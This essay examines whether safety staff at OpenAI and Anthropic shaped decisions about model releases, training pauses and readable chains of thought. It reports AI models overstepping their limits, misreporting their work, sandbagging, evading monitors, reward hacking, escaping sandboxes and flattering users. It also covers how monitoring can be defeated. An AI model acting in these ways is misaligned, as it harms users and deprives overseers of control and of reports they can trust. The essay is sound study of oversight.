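His team practised the tests in the weeks before the launch. It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the process had been intense and that the team didn't want to repeat it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been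 stressful. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

These accounts agree on the fixed date and the single week but disagree about whether a week was enough. GPT-4o's passing doesn't settle this, since the employees who complained had expected it to pass. How much time a test needs depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If an earlier version scored far below it, the final version is unlikely to cross it, and a week may be plenty to confirm that. A week is too short for the deeper tests needed if the earlier version came close.

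When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, it said only that the model did not score above medium risk. Outsiders couldn't judge how far below the limit the model had scored, because OpenAI didn't publish the scorecard until August 8, almost three months later.

The single week also covered only the Preparedness evaluations. OpenAI had more than 100 outside red teamers, people who probe a model for faults, working in 45 languages from early March to late June. So the safety testing as a whole lasted much longer than readers of the Post's story might think, but it was still going on more than a month after the launch.

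The four questions have these answers:

1. Employees complained before the launch, and the preparedness team raised the problem of time in April. No written objection is public, so this rests on what anonymous people told a newspaper about two months after the launch.
2. The objectors had no formal authority over the date. Leaders had set it, and the Safety Advisory Group could only advise.
3. The launch went ahead in May. The April conversation did produce the fallback plan, though, and the company later promised more time for testing.
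4. The multimedia features may have been late for ordinary engineering reasons as well as for safety. The promise of more time came in reply to a critical newspaper story, when it cost OpenAI little to make.

The fallback plan is the best evidence of influence here. It let Murati and her colleagues respond to an alarming result and still keep the launch date, when they would otherwise have had to choose between launching a model they had reason to worry about and calling off the launch. Researchers have a better chance of being heard if they arrange an easy way to follow their advice before they know what that advice will be. But the tests found nothing alarming enough to trigger the plan, so nobody knows whether the leaders would have followed it.

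William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, so he must have been describing earlier launches, and the rush over GPT-4o was probably not an isolated case.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Eleven months later, OpenAI shipped an update to the same model even though some of its testers had raised a doubt about it. The main source is OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). Sycophancy here means an excessive tendency to please. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

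OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. To limit the damage, late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from a combination of changes. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, such as an enthusiastic yes when they ask whether to quit their job. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that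 limited sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm done by malicious users. An A/B test compared the reactions of a small number of users on the new version with those of people on the old one, and the users on the new version seemed to like it. Finally, experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

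The testers didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of this had led to a required pre-release test. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

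In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the A/B result was hard information, a number anybody could check, while the testers had soft information, a feeling they couldn't fully explain. Willison (2025), commenting on the review, thought the biggest mistake was to go with the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. The A/B test was also close to useless for catching sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the model, and a sycophantic model gives people answers they like.

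"Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The executives had some reason to discount the complaint if testers had said something similar about most of those updates and no harm had followed, but the decision looks much worse if testers had said it only about this one. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raise such doubts, which would be the most useful information for judging the decision.

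Other staff gave partial explanations in public, two of which are quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Neither explanation conflicts with the review, but they show that the people closest to the model didn't immediately agree on what had gone wrong.

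OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, hallucination or personality, would count as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- Staff would test for sycophancy before each deployment.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
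- The company would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The first change was the largest, because until then OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

This case is stronger evidence on the first of the four questions than the 2024 launch. OpenAI admits that testers raised the doubt before the decision, and a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. The testers had no formal authority, and they may not have been safety researchers, since OpenAI describes them as model designers. The case therefore shows how the company treated expert judgement in general.

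The testers' doubts did not stop the launch. OpenAI withdrew the update after only a few days because of what it saw in early use, including complaints from users, and would almost certainly have done so if no tester had spoken. The testers more plausibly influenced the change in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI could have only added an automated test for sycophancy, but it also decided to give more weight to testers' impressions. Public embarrassment explains why OpenAI changed something, but hardly why it made this second change. The most likely reason is that the testers had been right.

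### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

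In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission and turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Journal. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model claimed to have taken actions it had not.

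The model had improved in one respect: it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within the scope of the task. For example, an agent asked to update a spreadsheet might find that the file is locked. A lazy agent would stop, while one trained to push through obstacles might look for a colleague's password. If it then reports only that the spreadsheet is up to date, the user never finds out what it did. Ideally, the agent would explain the obstacle and ask the user how to proceed.

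OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders can't say how far it fell short. The comparison with its predecessor is also less clear than the 0% in OpenAI's launch announcement suggests. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. The released model behaved well in one set of tests but not in another, so a company's decision can depend heavily on which tests it looks at.

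#### Whose objection it was

The clearest statement that researchers influenced the outcome is in Beaumont's Associated Press article, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, which says OpenAI was acting on concerns "voiced by its researchers". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing.

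These reports are weaker evidence of informal influence than they may seem. None of them names a researcher other than Jain, quotes a memo or mentions anybody at OpenAI who wanted to release the model. "Voiced" could mean that staff argued hard with management, or that they ran the usual tests and wrote up the results. It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain announced it, but under the Preparedness Framework leadership decides, and a head of safety systems has far more standing than the people who ran the tests.

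The findings came before the decision, the researchers who ran the tests presumably had no veto, and the October launch did not happen. The fourth question remains, and several other explanations for the launch not happening are possible.

#### What else could explain it

The first is bad timing. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around its network restrictions, and only days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed government websites. According to Mint, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that got around the restrictions. But Astra had the same kind of weakness, and if customers had then caught it exceeding its permissions, OpenAI would have struggled to explain why it had released the model. These incidents probably made executives take the test results more seriously. The results are still needed to explain the decision,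 because without them OpenAI would have had no particular reason to hold back this model.

Political pressure is a weaker explanation. Altman had recently joined calls to slow the industry down, and cancelling a launch the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump helped show that he meant it. But CBS News reported that Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and rejected stronger guardrails, so OpenAI had little to gain from him by cancelling. It may have had more to gain from members of Congress and the public.

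Some people will always suspect that a company is seeking publicity when it hints that its model is too powerful to sell. Jackson expected this reaction and thought it mostly mistaken. Investors had been responding badly to talk of unsafe models, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI had to give up a new product a day before its annual developer conference. Admitting that a model misreports its own work also makes it less attractive to businesses that want to delegate work to it.

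The explanation I find hardest to dismiss for the scale of the researchers' apparent success is that cancelling was cheap.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out only the week before, so customers still had a recent model (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The safety case and the commercial case also overlapped, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides it is a worse product. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the researchers' and the leader's interests were closely aligned (a high α), and the leader had less at stake (a smaller B) than the word "flagship" suggests. Leaders are most willing to follow advice under these conditions.

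#### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI kept working on the same underlying model. On October 26 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with separate tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI's *Safety* page also links to a GPT-6.1 Sol, so the company had not abandoned the whole 6.1 series.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Counting from an unknown day in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra. The Associated Press had called the decision a delay, while most other outlets called it a cancellation. In hindsight, "delay" better describes the effect on customers.

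OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. That resembles one of the two faults that led the company to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", apparently on this problem. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, in which case the delay achieved a good deal. Without scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI lowered its standard for release.

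OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi argues that similar test scores therefore probably mean the company is losing ground, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. If he is right, test results will become weaker evidence just as researchers come to depend on them to stop a launch.

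Even so, OpenAI abandoned a planned launch because of how a model behaved, whereas in April 2025 it had shipped one despite a doubt about behaviour. After the sycophancy update, it adopted a rule that deception and similar faults can block a launch, which may have contributed to the later decision. No source connects the two decisions, and the testers in 2026 also had firmer evidence than an impression. But the ignored warning could plausibly have had an effect through the rule more than a year later.

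### The adult mode that OpenAI dropped

Outside advisers as well as staff objected to OpenAI's plan to release an adult mode for ChatGPT, a feature that would have allowed erotic conversations. In January 2026, OpenAI told its council of advisers on wellbeing and AI that it was going ahead despite their concerns. Members were "unanimous—and furious", according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed in Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive whom OpenAI fired that month, had also opposed the plan.

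In March OpenAI halted the project indefinitely and said it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. Sources told the Financial Times that employees and investors had worried about risks to minors, unhealthy emotional dependence and whether the product suited OpenAI's mission. They said the company had already delayed the release while it debated whether to scrap the plan.

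The advisers objected before the decision and had no power to enforce their objections. The outcome changed, although an indefinite halt leaves OpenAI free to try again. But the advisers had objected unanimously in January and the company had overruled them, so their opposition alone can't explain the halt in March. By then investors also had doubts, OpenAI was shifting its attention towards business customers, and its engineers had struggled to keep illegal sexual content out of the model's answers.

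The staff who objected may still have influenced the outcome through the delay. If OpenAI had launched on its original schedule, the product would already have had users when the investors argued about it, and withdrawing it would have been much harder than not releasing it.

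## Decisions about training

A model in training is easier to drop than a released product because it has no users. The company saves checkpoints during a run, so if engineers dislike what the model has picked up, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, change something and continue from there, losing only the training since that point. The later someone notices a fault, the more training the company may lose by going back. If the fault surfaces after three weeks, people will argue for leaving it in.

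Training also involves far more decisions than release does, and most of them are small and technical. An RL run uses a large collection of environments, and somebody has to judge whether each one rewards the right thing. An executive has little at stake in any one of these decisions (in Aghion and Tirole's terms, B is tiny), and so has little reason to study it. A researcher who has read the scoring code will usually get their way, perhaps without having to persuade anyone. The same researcher has much less say over whether to start a very large run.

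### What outsiders get to see

Cancelling a scheduled release disappoints customers, but a company can reverse part of a training run without anyone outside noticing. Some models never reach a release decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes one that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data, although the company had no plans to release it. The public learned of it from the August 2026 risk report.

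Companies can also be slow to find out what their own models have done. Anthropic's first search missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company discovered the incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning environments.

Employees sometimes give outsiders the first hint of a decision about training. Axios reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing down its testing. Days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on Astra. But outsiders mostly depend on what a company publishes, and it may choose the episodes in which it behaved well. Nearly everything known about the next two cases comes from a post that Anthropic wrote while defending its safety record.

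### Three days of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Claude Opus 4.6. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two signs. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from a checkpoint saved before these habits appeared, and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

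Anthropic writes that "we noticed" the notes but doesn't say who found the problem. By that spring it had an automated review of its environments before and during training, so the first warning could have come from a monitor or from a person reading the model's answers. Anthropic also doesn't name whoever ordered the reversal. It says the reversal lost three days of training, but not how much money or computing power that represented, or whether it delayed the model's release.

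The finding came before the decision and the outcome changed, so two of the four questions have clear answers. The question of formal authority is harder, since nobody needed informal influence if the people running the training were entitled to roll it back. A team with no interest in safety might also have rolled it back, because a coding model that addresses imaginary reviewers and buries its answers in disclaimers is a worse product.

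The reversal was easy because someone caught the problem early. Anthropic had not noticed that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to reward hack until late in training. It has since been building tools to monitor for such behaviour. Staff who build a good monitor may influence many later decisions, because they make it easier to act on a worry.

### The review of RL environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

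In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying system, while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Each repaired environment also had to pass a new review before entering another training run.

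A month-long freeze affects everyone who builds environments, so a senior person probably approved it, though Anthropic doesn't say who. Staff close to the training would have been best placed to supply the reasons Anthropic gives, since hardly anyone else could have known that the review process was failing. Informal influence is therefore more plausible here than in the February rollback. Outside criticism may also have influenced the decision. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reported that the accident had affected around 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes.

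Leaving decisions to small teams also has a disadvantage. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers dismissed these flags, but a reviewer with a long queue and a colleague waiting for an environment would be tempted to let it through, and an executive is unlikely to check. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

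Anthropic later produced evidence that could make such flags harder to dismiss. It trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and none of the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved as much. Training only on flawed environments exaggerates the effect, so the result doesn't show how much harm would follow if 10% of the environments were flawed. But a reviewer who wants to block an environment can now cite an experiment, which is much stronger evidence than a feeling that the scoring looks wrong.

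Anthropic says more about who was behind a second change that April. It says its security team "proactively directed" a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is the clearest example in Anthropic's account of a staff team recognising a risk first and the rest of the company changing its work in response, although security staff aren't quite the same as safety researchers and must have had senior leaders' backing to move so many people.

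### The pauses of 2026

The later pauses were larger, and the companies announced them publicly. Both had found that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, OpenAI's at Hugging Face and Anthropic's in three incidents. The table shows what each company then stopped, based on the companies' posts and press reports of them.

| Company | What it stopped | When | What resumed |
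|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Straight after the Hugging Face incident in July | Individual workloads, once OpenAI judged each one safe |
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
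| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until August 28 | That run, though OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental ones |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | About September 20 to October 1 | RL training and internal use, without internet access |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed on August 31 | Most RL, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier |

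OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It doesn't estimate the cost of the delays, but it does estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. Because this expense continues as long as the monitoring does, it may be a larger concession to safety than a single two-week pause.

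A pause can also delay safety researchers' work, since they need to run the same models. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first.

OpenAI paused training in September after a model in training escaped onto the live internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to September 2, but September 20 is more likely because the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. According to Beaumont, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the company to judge whether it had met that condition.

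During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed training. It published its explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23, three weeks after the restart, so outside experts couldn't use it to object before training resumed.

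The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every fault affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

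#### Anthropic's position that no pause was required

On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that it did not need to pause. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause, and Axios presented the two companies as publicly diverging. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training.

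Judging by the dates, some of Anthropic's RL was probably on hold on the day it published the report. The incidents came to light in late July, and the suspension lasted "several weeks" and was mostly over by August 31. The two positions are compatible, because a company can suspend its riskier environments while the rest of its training continues. But someone reading the risk report in mid-August would have had little reason to suspect a suspension. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the report's cut-off date at July 15, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

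Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It argued against a higher estimate partly on the grounds that its monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. thezvi objected that Anthropic hadn't noticed its models' unintended access to the internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. This is a strong objection to relying on the monitors. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been fully satisfied with them either, since during the later suspension it built a new classifier before restarting most of the work.

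### What explains the pauses

The incidents best explain the timing of these decisions. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face attack, and the September pause began when a model reached the internet. Anthropic suspended its environments after discovering what its own models had done. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in a post the same day it named the incident as one of two developments behind the slowdown, along with preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity.

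That second development would bring in the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune says committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. The framework probably made a pause easier to argue for, but the dates don't fit well with a pause triggered by that threshold. OpenAI described the two-week pause as finished on August 18, so it would have begun by August 4, three days before OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI then restarted its largest run on August 28 and formally declared Astra Critical on September 1. The company may have acted early as a precaution and met the framework's requirements by the end of August, but it wasn't simply following a rule triggered by a test score.

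Anthropic suspended RL environments even though its safety framework did not oblige it to. The company had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The replacement policy lists safety goals that GovAI describes as "no hard commitments".

There is little direct evidence of staff pressure before the August pauses. Dan Shipper, head of the media and software company Every, told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers, who had learned that the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued that more researchers would leave OpenAI if it didn't pause. Both men were outsiders. If Freedman is right, researchers may have influenced the decision without asking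 for anything, because executives could foresee the departures. No public account names an employee who asked for the August or September pause, or quotes an executive citing staff opinion as the reason for it.

Better evidence of concern appeared in late November, after both companies had resumed most of their work. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays that some insiders thought the problems could be fixed while others wanted training to stop. The sources were mostly anonymous, and the number who favoured a halt is unknown. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also quotes Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, who thought attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories began to shift in June. If so, some of the concern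 predated the July disclosures, but this is one person's impression of his acquaintances.

If staff pressure had been the main cause, the pauses would probably have lasted until the worried staff were satisfied. OpenAI resumed on October 1, and some of its employees reportedly still wanted training to stop almost eight weeks later. They may not yet have held that view in September, or may have been too few to affect the decision. Either way, the company restarted when it judged its defences good enough.

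Researchers probably had more influence over what counted as good enough. Someone had to decide which environments were high-risk, what the new classifier should catch and how much evidence of good behaviour a large run needed. Executives defer most readily on narrow technical questions like these. The incidents made others more willing to listen to the people who could answer them, and everyone wanted answers quickly while a run was stopped. This is an inference from how the companies describe the work, since neither has published the discussions behind it.

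The November coverage also contains a sign of influence over pretraining, the stage where safety staff usually have least. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. The article doesn't give the length of the delay or identify who asked for it. The security team that had taken researchers away from pretraining in April is an obvious candidate, but executives who had just seen their models break into three organisations could have decided on the delay themselves.

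## Rules and customs that researchers helped to write

A researcher who wins an argument about one training run may have to win it again on the next. Writing the outcome into a policy avoids this, because anyone who wants to depart from the policy then has to explain why, even if the researcher has left the company.

Whoever drafts a rule also benefits from timing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader checks advice least when she has little at stake, and a definition in an appendix matters little to an executive on the day she approves it. Two years later, the same definition may determine whether a flagship model needs another month of testing. But executives can usually rewrite a rule they approved, and they have most reason to do so once it becomes burdensome.

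Safety frameworks spread partly by imitation. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited others for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Twelve companies had frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues reviewed them.

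Some of this drafting now has legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Guidance that a safety team wrote for internal use can therefore become an obligation, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

Companies rarely disclose who wrote which part of their rules. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers" for their insights, but this doesn't show whose views prevailed. The custom of keeping models' reasoning readable is easier to trace because researchers signed their names to it.

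### Readable chains of thought

AI companies had models write out their reasoning because it made the models more capable, but it also turned out to be useful for safety. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack partly by reading the models' reasoning.

The custom rests largely on an experiment by OpenAI researchers, published in March 2025 as *CoT Monitoring*. They found that models often wrote openly about their plans to cheat on a task. When such thoughts were penalised strongly enough during training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The researchers therefore advised against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

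In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) turned this concern into a request to the whole industry. Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, but they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, who had the authority to grant the request at OpenAI.

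The authors asked developers to do three things:

- Develop tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.
- Publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and limitations.
- Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. A developer considering a design without readable reasoning might ask whether to proceed, and then document the decision in the system card. The paper left room for judgement, accepting that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large gain in alignment. It also warned that a model's reasoning can look harmless while harmful reasoning happens internally, where nobody can read it.

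#### How far companies adopted it

OpenAI has published the most evidence of adoption. In December 2025, it released a set of tests with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. It later added test results to its system cards for models as far back as o3, and released data and code so that other developers could report their own. By November 2026, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

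On September 29, 2026, OpenAI also published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders should not have access to a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A grader is a model that scores another model's work, and its score feeds into the reward. A grader without access to the reasoning can't reward the model for making that reasoning look innocent.

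This was already OpenAI's policy, and Pachocki says the company's efforts to preserve readable reasoning began with its first reasoning models, which came out before the 2025 paper. So the paper can't have caused OpenAI's restraint. It may have influenced the published tests, which closely match the paper's first two requests, but OpenAI's own researchers could have wanted the tests anyway.

OpenAI had also broken the policy by accident. In May 2026 its staff published *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, after a new automated scan found that graders in some earlier runs had seen the chain of thought. They found no clear reduction in monitorability, though they couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. They sent an early draft to Redwood Research and added information that Redwood's reviewer had found missing. Given this effort, OpenAI evidently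 thinks it has to justify even an accidental breach.

In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. He was reassured mainly because the monitorability score had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI had also rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected.

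The reviewer described damage that the score could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose that in 0.1% of those the model mentioned wanting power, and the grader marked it down. That would be only 15 episodes in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip), but in a very large run they might teach the model not to mention such goals. The rest of its reasoning could stay just as readable. Monitors would probably still catch harmful actions, but researchers would lose an early warning about what the model wanted.

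Anthropic has had at least three accidents of this kind, according to Redwood Research. The first, with Claude Opus 4, came from a miscommunication. The second was a technical error that affected a small number of episodes near the end of training Opus 4.6. The third was the error that affected Mythos Preview, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Nobody at either company seems to have argued for grading the chain of thought; they agreed on the rule but lacked the software to enforce it.

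#### Astra became harder to read anyway

Following the rule perfectly would not have guaranteed readable models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the system card a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had given the model that instruction, and that it had found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

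OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. One piece of evidence was a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, some of that drop could have come from the monitors seeing less of it. Tests that directly check what a model did are more convincing.

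Part of the dispute was about Astra's design. An ordinary model passes its work through perhaps 100 layers before it writes each piece of text. OpenAI used a method called recurrent depth, which runs some of the layers repeatedly. A 100-layer model that ran a block of 20 layers four times would go through 160 layers for each piece of text. It could then do more of its thinking in numbers that people can't read, and less in writing.

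Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the method so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Some experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

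Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such changes in design. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which Pachocki and colleagues (2026) published in November, partly supports him. They used two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything, and how well it can control what it writes. Better prediction of text during pretraining improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over writing. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. But some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning, which partly supports the critics.

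OpenAI did much of what the 2025 paper recommended. It measured monitorability, published a bad result, and presumably considered that result before going ahead. The paper recommended nothing beyond that and set no minimum score. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the reporting is also becoming less voluntary in Europe, because the EU's code of practice turns it into a filing to the AI Office.

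A stricter rule would cost money. OpenAI found in its December 2025 research that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. The researchers called this extra cost a "monitorability tax". How much of it a company will pay is a better measure of its commitment than whether it hides the chain of thought from graders, which costs comparatively little.

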